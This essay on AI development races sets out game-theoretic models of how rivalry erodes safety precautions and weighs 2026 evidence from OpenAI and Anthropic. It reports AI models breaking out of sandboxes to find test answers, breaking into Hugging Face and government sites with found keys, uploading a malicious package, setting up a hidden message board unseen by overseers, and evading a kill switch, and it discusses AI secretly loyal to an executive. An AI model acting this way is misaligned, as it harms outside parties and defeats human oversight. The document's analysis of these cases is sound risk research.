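A head of government would have the easiest path to seizing power. Presidents and prime ministers can lawfully tell ministries and armies to adopt AI, and each step could look like modernisation until hardly anyone was left who could refuse an order. To prevent this, courts and legislators would have to object to the early steps, which would give them few grounds for doing so.

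A company's chief executive has no army, but decides how the company trains the AI systems that governments buy. The main danger from a company is therefore that it sells governments systems that are secretly loyal to its chief executive. An executive could also make a deal with a head of government, who would supply the legal authority and the troops.

A coup of this kind could also end with the plotters losing control of the AI. As a reader of the coup report pointed out, plotters who use AI in place of people have to trust it with the seizure of power, and have few people left who could keep it in check. If the AI had its own goals, the plotters would have removed obstacles to its pursuing them.

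Precautions against one danger can make the other worse. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence should refuse some orders from its operators, as a soldier should refuse an illegal one. But an AI that can refuse orders is harder to correct if its judgement is bad. Developers could try to train it to refuse to help with a coup but never resist being switched off. That training might not still work in a system much more intelligent than its developers, which is part of the unsolved problem of alignment.

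### What a careful winner could do

Aschenbrenner thinks that a large lead would make the world safer if a democracy had it. The democracy could first use the lead to make time for safety work. A project two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it could trust its AI, or move much of its compute to alignment research, and still be in front, while a project only two months ahead would be overtaken.

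The winner could also use its lead to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. Fearon, who doubts that AGI will let one great power conquer another, worries more that it will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons. If everyone on Earth could design a deadly infectious disease, he argues, more than one of eight billion people would try. A winner with much better AI might detect such attempts, develop vaccines quickly and prevent others from building similarly dangerous AI. A singleton could in principle do this and otherwise leave people alone.

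Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. He calls American leadership the only approach that has been shown to work. But the Baruch plan failed when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as much as the United States did. The treaty is at least as good an example of rivals cooperating as of one country using its lead.

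A careful winner would also need the patience to delay its own AI while rivals were catching up, and the restraint to give up or share its power once the danger had passed. A project with excellent engineers might still have leaders who lacked that restraint. If the winner had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody else could make it keep its promises.

A company could use a lead to make its own AI safer, but it has no authority to stop anyone else. An intelligence agency could sabotage dangerous projects abroad, though few people could check whether it had chosen the right ones. A government could negotiate a treaty and enforce it. Any of them could use the extra time in secret, but a secret project would have to reveal at least some of what it had built to persuade other countries to accept its rules.

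## Do models of a race predict that developers will take fewer precautions?

Most models predict that developers will take fewer precautions if they care a great deal about who wins and can go noticeably faster by being careless. If either condition holds only weakly, some of the same models predict full precautions. The models differ on whether secrecy helps.

### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

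A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

µ is how much capability matters compared with carelessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which is enough for the weakest possible team to draw level with the strongest if µ = 1 but makes little difference if µ = 10.

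In the model, a team with no rivals would choose full safety because it would gain nothing by hurrying, so all the risk comes from competition.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. They begin with teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. These teams face the same problem, so they all choose the same safety level, *s*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

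- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it, while a win by an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*).

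If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose 1.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. Both teams would gain from an agreement to take full precautions, because each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would rise to 0.5. But a team that took full precautions alone would win only one time in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125.

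### What changes when teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability (private information) and teams that know everyone's (public information).

With private information, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the more capable a team is, the more precautions it takes.

With public information, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its capability lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be at most *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

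Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. In each case safety cannot exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

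For two teams, the formulas give these risks.

| Enmity and µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

These results are useful for comparing one kind of race with another, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of *e* and µ.

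Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands has to consider that it may be about to win anyway, in which case cutting precautions would only endanger its victory. A team that knows it is weak has less reason to take precautions, since it will probably lose unless it cuts them. Two teams that know they are almost level have the strongest reason to cut precautions, because a small change in safety could decide the race. Private information is therefore dangerous when every team is weak, and public information when the top two are close. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close, which is why public information is riskier when µ = 2.

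Public information can be safer when enmity is low, as the third row shows, because a second team that can see it is behind would rather let a careful leader win than gamble on overtaking it. With *e* = 0.5, a leader can take full precautions if it is ahead by at least 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time when µ = 1. With private information, no team can tell that it is safely ahead, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety of only 0.67. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows, up to the limit of 1, but raises the safety of a team with private information by only a third. Even with low enmity, though, public information is riskier when µ = 2.

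Adding teams usually increases the risk. With *e* = 1, µ = 2 and no information, the risk rises from 0% for two teams to 60% for five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk in that case falls from 3% for two teams to 1.3% for five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

### A leader that misjudges its lead

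Armstrong and colleagues assume that whatever the teams know is correct. Applying their public-information rule to what a leader believes about its lead goes beyond their paper.

Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. If it knows this, it chooses a safety of 0.6, and the risk is 40%. If it wrongly believes it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses a safety of 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. It would have won either way, so it gained nothing by taking fewer precautions.

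The opposite mistake, overestimating one's lead, does less damage in this example. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 but thinks it is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. A rival that knows the true margin can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.5. The risk of disaster is then about 50%, compared with 90% if both had known the true margin.

A secret project could lead its rivals to underestimate or overestimate the competition. They might not know it exists, and so feel no pressure from it. But if they suspect that it is close behind and can't check, they may hurry unnecessarily.

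### If precautions cost less speed

In the 2013 model, precautions always slow a team down, and full precautions lower its score by 1. Suppose they lowered it by *k* instead, so that the score was *c* − *ks*. Dividing every team's score by *k* doesn't change who wins, and it turns the score into *c*/*k* − *s*. This is the original model with µ/*k* in place of µ, so halving the amount that precautions take off a score has the same effect as doubling µ.

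With *e* = 1 and µ = 1, halving the cost of precautions would move the teams from the first row of the table of risks to the second. The risk would fall from 50% to zero with no information, from 67% to 33% with private information, and from 67% to 42% with public information.

The models are about precautions that take extra time, such as long tests and pauses before deployment. Some precautions may not delay a developer because, as Brundage objects, an AI may have to be safe to be useful.

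Making the technology itself safer, as distinct from making precautions easier to take, can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that eventually masters the technology completely can use it without risk.

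In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can settle on waiting, and if the other state catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A discovery that cut the danger of each use from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because states that had been waiting would start deploying. Further improvements would then reduce the risk, since both states would already be deploying their most powerful version every time.

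Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity reduces risk more dependably. In their model, it never makes the least risky equilibrium more dangerous and often makes that equilibrium safer.

### When luck also decides the winner

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, but real research is less predictable. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number, *m*, sets how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. If *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time if *m* = 6 and about 88% if *m* = 20.

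A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions is more likely to change the result. Luck also affects whether openness helps. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, states that discover they are close have less to gain from cutting precautions, and states that discover they are far apart compete less. A state that doesn't even know its own capability is still never more dangerous than one that knows only its own.

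Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as research advances. At first, nobody knows which approach will work, so extra effort may achieve nothing. Later, the remaining steps are clearer, and whoever takes them fastest will probably win. On this view, sharing information about capabilities helps most early on and may become dangerous near the end.

If these models are right, a developer that feels certain it is close to AGI is more likely to cut precautions than one that is unsure, even if their true prospects are the same. Exaggerated claims about how soon AGI will arrive could therefore make a race more dangerous.

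### Developers that fall behind

In the 2013 model with public information, the most dangerous race is a close one, but Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous. Two evenly matched states can both use a version of the technology they understand well. A lagging state knows less, so it can achieve the same performance only by taking a bigger risk. It takes that risk if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a decent chance of success. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

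A state that is very far behind has so little chance of winning that it doesn't try. The risk can therefore rise as it begins to catch up, then fall once it draws level. The risk falls only if being level makes both states patient. This can happen in the model because each state can hope to be the first to master the technology completely, after which it can win without risk.

People who play simplified races in experiments behave somewhat as this model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they took account of their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain these decisions.

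*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI models play this kind of game. The player who makes the most progress wins a prize of 100. Unsafe development is faster, but each unsafe choice makes the winner more likely to suffer a setback. The loser faces no such risk. The AI models followed more extreme strategies than people did. The results are only weak evidence about how AI companies behave, because the players were risking a prize, not anyone's life.

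### Developers that can watch and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once and cannot react to what the others do. Real developers can speed up if a rival does, and this threat might lead both to go slowly.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They avoid this risk if neither gets ahead of safety research, which the paper calls pacing.

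Whether firms race or pace depends on how dangerous and how profitable racing is. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The danger is a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, adjusted for how it grows as the firms race.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot settle on permanent pacing.
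- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may either race or pace. Pacing is better for both, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a firm gains by pausing for a while.

In one example, *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the hazard of 0.9 falls between the two limits, 0.5 and 1. A firm slightly in the lead then lets its rival catch up if it expects both to pace afterwards, but won't give up its lead if it expects the rival to go on racing.

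In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to sustain, partly because firms that keep to it give up less speed. But if the danger is low enough, the firms can still end up racing even when safety research moves almost as fast as they do.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and each firm's progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing too. At intermediate hazards, pacing may therefore be possible only if new abilities become public quickly enough. If the hazard is high enough, firms can pace however long the delay, and if it is low, they can't pace even with a very short delay.

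In the 2013 model, where each team chooses once, knowing more about rivals often gives a team a reason to take more risk. When developers can respond to each other, knowing more can make the race safer, because it also lets them check that others are keeping to a safe pace. Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted that secrecy could make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

This check doesn't apply to a project whose existence is secret, because rivals that don't know about it can't threaten to speed up in response. Fudenberg and Koh may also understate the danger from hidden systems, because in their model a system creates risk only after its firm deploys it publicly. An AI system that a company uses for its own research could escape before it is publicly deployed.

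Sharing technology might persuade a rival not to race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and its rival agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. In the model, such a pact can hold without anyone to enforce it. But a leader that wants to keep its project secret has less to offer in exchange.

### Does one winner take everything?

In the 2013 model, losing to a rival that succeeds can still be worth something, because enmity can be lower than 1. If *e* = 0.5, it is worth half as much as winning. But the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several developers might run dangerous tests before one of them succeeds, and the losers might carry on afterwards.

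Emery-Xu and colleagues examine what happens if the loser's precautions matter too. For two states with no information about capabilities, *e* = 1, µ = 1 and no luck, the risk is 50% if only the winner's safety counts, as before. If the loser's counts equally, each state chooses a safety of 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%. Each state's precautions still reduce its chance of winning by as much, but now affect only half of the danger it faces if it wins. A race can therefore be more dangerous when the winner doesn't take everything, if the losers can still cause accidents of their own.

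Sharing the rewards can also make developers more careful, especially if customers avoid careless firms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market's benefits in each round in proportion to their speed. A careless developer that is twice as fast as a careful rival gets two-thirds of the benefit, compared with half if it were careful too. But if customers find out it ignored safety, it gets nothing. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any final prize, a developer with a careful rival can therefore expect to gain less by being careless if the chance of being found out is more than 25%. This gives a company with customers a reason for caution that a secret government project doesn't have.

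*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together spend more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, each firm still tries to build AGI even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. This is because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning but would still suffer if another firm's AGI caused a catastrophe.

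Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, infers that a firm's call for common rules may be partly self-interested, because rules that bind everyone also reduce the pressure on the firm itself. The same reasoning could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. It doesn't show that this is their motive, and they might also exaggerate the danger or hope that regulation will hurt their competitors more.

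The prize may also be smaller than the racers believe, because a winner that loses control of its AI gains no advantage from it. For that reason, *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is worth somewhat less than it appears, even when rivals are making no progress. In the 2013 model, a developer that accepts this has less reason to trade safety for speed.

### Who is harmed by a disaster?

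In the 2013 model, a disaster is equally bad for every team. If it harmed only the developer that caused it, each developer would suffer all the harm from its own mistakes but have less reason to worry about other developers' mistakes.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race in which carelessness harms only the careless developer. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while careless ones skip them and move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful, as in models of evolution, rather than calculate the best choice.

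A simplified version shows how carelessness can spread. Suppose careless developers are twice as fast as careful ones, precautions cost nothing, and developers earn nothing before the race ends. Rewards are measured per unit of time, since whoever finishes a race sooner can start another. Two careful developers each get half the prize on average. Two careless ones finish in half the time, so each gets twice as much per unit of time, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. The careless pair therefore does better than the careful pair if the risk of a setback is below 50%, and worse if it is above 50%.

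In the model, a careless developer always finishes before a careful one. If the two kinds are equally common, and no other developer wins the prize when a careless one has a setback, carelessness is the more rewarding strategy until the risk of a setback reaches about 83%. When the risk is between 50% and 83%, developers copy the careless strategy even though they would all do better if everyone were careful.

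*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises Han and colleagues' findings on regulation. Punishing all careless developers makes unsafe behaviour less common in this middle range, but when the risk is low, it also slows innovation that would have been worth the danger. Punishing only developers that break a voluntary promise to be careful mostly avoids this problem while still reducing unsafe behaviour where it matters.

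The warning about too much regulation makes sense when an accident ruins one developer and the others can try again. It doesn't apply to an existential catastrophe, which would harm many people outside the race and leave no later round in which faster progress could make up for the loss.

Stafford and colleagues test whether their results hold when a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it. Their main findings about safer technology and frustrated laggards do, because each state still wants to win and can still trade safety for performance. But each state has one less reason to hurry, since it no longer needs to finish before a reckless rival causes a disaster for everyone.

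People may also disagree about how bad a shared disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that minds disaster less takes fewer precautions, and that a more careful rival responds by taking fewer too. They suggest that autocracies are more likely to mind disaster less, but this is an assumption about how such governments weigh casualties, not a result of the model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a potential disaster may make no difference to whether developers deploy a dangerous system. A disaster that harms winner and loser alike affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. For example, if a developer expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system immediately, waiting would not protect it, so it may as well try to win.

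The cancellation requires that the developer can't change the risk. In the 2013 model the developer can, because the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster. The size of the disaster also matters in that model, because it affects enmity, *e*. If a disaster would be far worse than losing to a rival, the difference between winning and losing is small by comparison, and *e* is close to 0.

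In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a disaster has to be before two states would choose to pause. In their model, a state either races, which brings a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which brings none but makes it less likely to win. They use *C* for how bad disaster is relative to the value of winning safely.

For two equally capable states that gain nothing from a rival's success, with only a little uncertainty about the result (0.1 on the model's scale), the formulas give two thresholds.

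| How bad disaster is | What the states do |
|---|---|
| *C* below about 1.6 | Both race |
| *C* between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other |
| *C* above about 8.9 | Both pause, and each would do so even if the other raced |

If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races for a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

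The 2013 model can use low enmity to represent a disaster that is worse than winning is good, though they present this possibility as a departure from that model. When a loser gains nothing from its rival's success, *C* = 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.38, and *C* = 8.9 to one of about 0.10. Their model differs instead in that states have only two choices, the better-placed state doesn't always win, and two outcomes can be stable in the same race.

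The thresholds also depend on assuming a 15% risk and treating each state as a single actor that makes one decision. But leaders act on how bad they think each outcome would be, even if they are wrong. A government that sees its rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction has an enmity close to 1. In this example, it would race even if it knew that its rival had paused.

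## Has competition made AI developers less careful in practice?

Competition has weakened some of AI companies' safety promises, and the evidence for this includes statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. There is much less evidence that competition caused the accidents of 2026. That year, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its best models while its rivals carried on.

### Telling haste from ignorance

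A lapse supports premise 3 only if the developer would have been more careful without rivals. Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet through a gap in a firewall. Outsiders would see the same accident whether or not competition caused it. If no engineer had thought of the gap, a developer with no rivals would probably have missed it too. But if the engineers had asked for another week to check the firewall, and their managers had refused because a competitor was about to launch, competition would be to blame.

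The best evidence is therefore a record of the developer's reasons, such as a policy that mentions rivals or testimony from people who were there. Without such a record, the link to competition is inferred from timing and the developer's motives rather than documented. Timing is weak evidence because the leading companies have been competing the whole time, so any lapse will coincide with some rival's launch. A company might also be less careful to save money or please investors, even without a close competitor.

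### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest documented case is a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which abilities are too dangerous to develop or release without extra safeguards. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used the clause.

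Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. There is no documented link between this change and competition.

*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it discovered that its models had certain dangerous abilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cited competition as a reason, telling Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but this is how a race weakens precautions even among people who would prefer to take them.

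Other changes are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for help with biological and chemical weapons, but nothing in the list connects them to competition. A company can move a threshold because it has learned more about the danger or because the old one had become inconvenient.

### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model released that month. Anonymous sources familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

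Testing a model for longer helps only if the tests can find more problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. OpenAI first tried the model in limited use inside the company, where it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI then suspended access to the model and designed new tests. Running the old tests for another month might have found nothing, so OpenAI seems to have missed the failures more because it didn't know what to test for than because it rushed.

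### The reported end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a company spokesperson's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and notes that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

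Both accounts describe senior researchers responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI adds that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. The dispute is about whether these people still form a team, which outsiders can't settle. The arrangement was not entirely new, since OpenAI had already said in 2025 that its preparedness work was spread across several teams.

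The reported motive was to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public, so any link to competition is an inference. Investors may want a lean company partly because it has strong competitors, but they also want this where competition is weak.

OpenAI had broken up other safety teams before. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved that team's seven employees to other work early in 2026. Their job was to promote the company's mission, so their transfer is little evidence of how well OpenAI tests its models. The closure of the Superalignment team in 2024 is more relevant. OpenAI had set up that team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and had promised it 20% of the company's compute over four years, but closed it within a year. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on resigning that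 safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is first-hand testimony that commercial aims crowded out safety, though Leike did not mention a particular rival.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a test, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article by Bilge (2026) for the campaign group ControlAI. They had also set up a hidden message board inside OpenAI, which the company took months to notice. Bilge adds, drawing on a talk by two OpenAI employees, that many of the models involved were still in training.

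OpenAI already had monitoring that might have helped, but it admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Wider monitoring would have taken compute away from research, so competition is a plausible reason for the gap, though this link is an inference. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, which would make the gap a mistake about where the danger lay.

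Anthropic's incidents look more like ordinary error, and no source gives evidence linking them to competition. A mistake in the network settings left Claude models connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner. The models scanned real addresses and got into real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that Anthropic found three such incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, and that two affected companies learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In its own assessment, it put part of the blame on the models for discounting signs that the systems were real.

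Other OpenAI agents misbehaved on government websites that summer. One group found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education. Another took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that neither case appeared to expose private information. Again, no public evidence connects the behaviour with a decision to save time.

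Meta and Google confirmed break-ins during their own tests. Four competitors thus had similar accidents within a few months. They may all have been hurrying, but they may also all have underestimated models' ability to escape a sandbox, which had only just appeared.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of carelessness. Many of these models escaped while their developers were testing how dangerous the models were, so a company that skipped the tests would have had fewer escapes to report. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing old records, which a less careful company might never have done.

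### A low risk for an uncomfortable reason

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

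Jurkovic and colleagues did this review fairly quickly and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, without the access to staff and data that METR had for its later study of research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The review does not say that competition made the safeguards weak. They may be weak because nobody yet knows how to build better ones. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. Competition pushes Anthropic to improve its models quickly, and by METR's estimate the company has been doing so at about twice its earlier pace. The link between competition and danger here is an inference about the future.

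For openness, the link is documented, because Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study of research speed to avoid helping other developers.

### OpenAI's pauses

Competition does not always override caution. OpenAI stopped training its best models twice in 2026, even though it was close to its rivals and stopping slowed it down somewhat each time.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level (Fortune, 2026). On 18 August, the company announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also kept many other Astra jobs suspended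 until they met a stricter security standard, and described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI now monitors its models at several stages, with tools ranging from detectors that examine a model's internal activity to automated investigators that read through what it has done. It estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. Even if all its compute went into running and monitoring such models, the models themselves would still get 1/1.2, or 83%, of it. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's model of research, OpenAI would then work at √0.83, or about 91%, of its former speed. Monitoring would therefore delay a developer much less than a long pause.

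Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. Days before the August announcement, it had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. OpenAI was therefore letting its closest rival gain on it while both were preparing to sell shares.

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be searching for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot. An automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached staff three minutes later, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned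 the run in which the escape happened. OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening its defences, which suggests that containing these models is difficult even for a developer that has slowed down to do it.

At the end of September, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company worried about what it might do without permission. Jain explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

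Other companies have made smaller sacrifices. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today (北京商报). Both companies have released some models to selected partners first.

All this is good evidence that competition does not always override caution, but the evidence has limits. OpenAI paused after its models had broken into another company, when lawmakers were already demanding action. Neither pause lasted more than two weeks, and both covered only part of the company's work. Axios observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping altogether. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework that had required it to stop, because most of the document dates from 2023, when the dangers were hypothetical. The new version might be stricter or looser.

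The pause may even have helped OpenAI compete. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that more OpenAI researchers would have left without it. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems. Good researchers are scarce, and they can easily find work at a rival they consider more responsible.

### Lawsuits and investigations

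Carelessness can also lead to investigations and lawsuits. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies after their agents' break-ins. Character.AI, which sells chatbot companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users before it went bankrupt in October.

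These penalties give a company a reason to prevent accidents that it would survive, but they work less well for the largest accidents. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, whether it causes that much damage or a hundred times more, and nobody could sue it after human extinction. Fear of lawsuits makes a developer more careful about existential risk only if the same precautions also prevent smaller accidents, as better sandboxes probably do.

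### What happened when airlines had to compete

Air travel is a useful comparison because the United States increased competition between airlines at a known date. Until 1978, the government decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Accident rates continued to fall after the Airline Deregulation Act ended most of those controls, although many people had feared that airlines would save money on maintenance and training.

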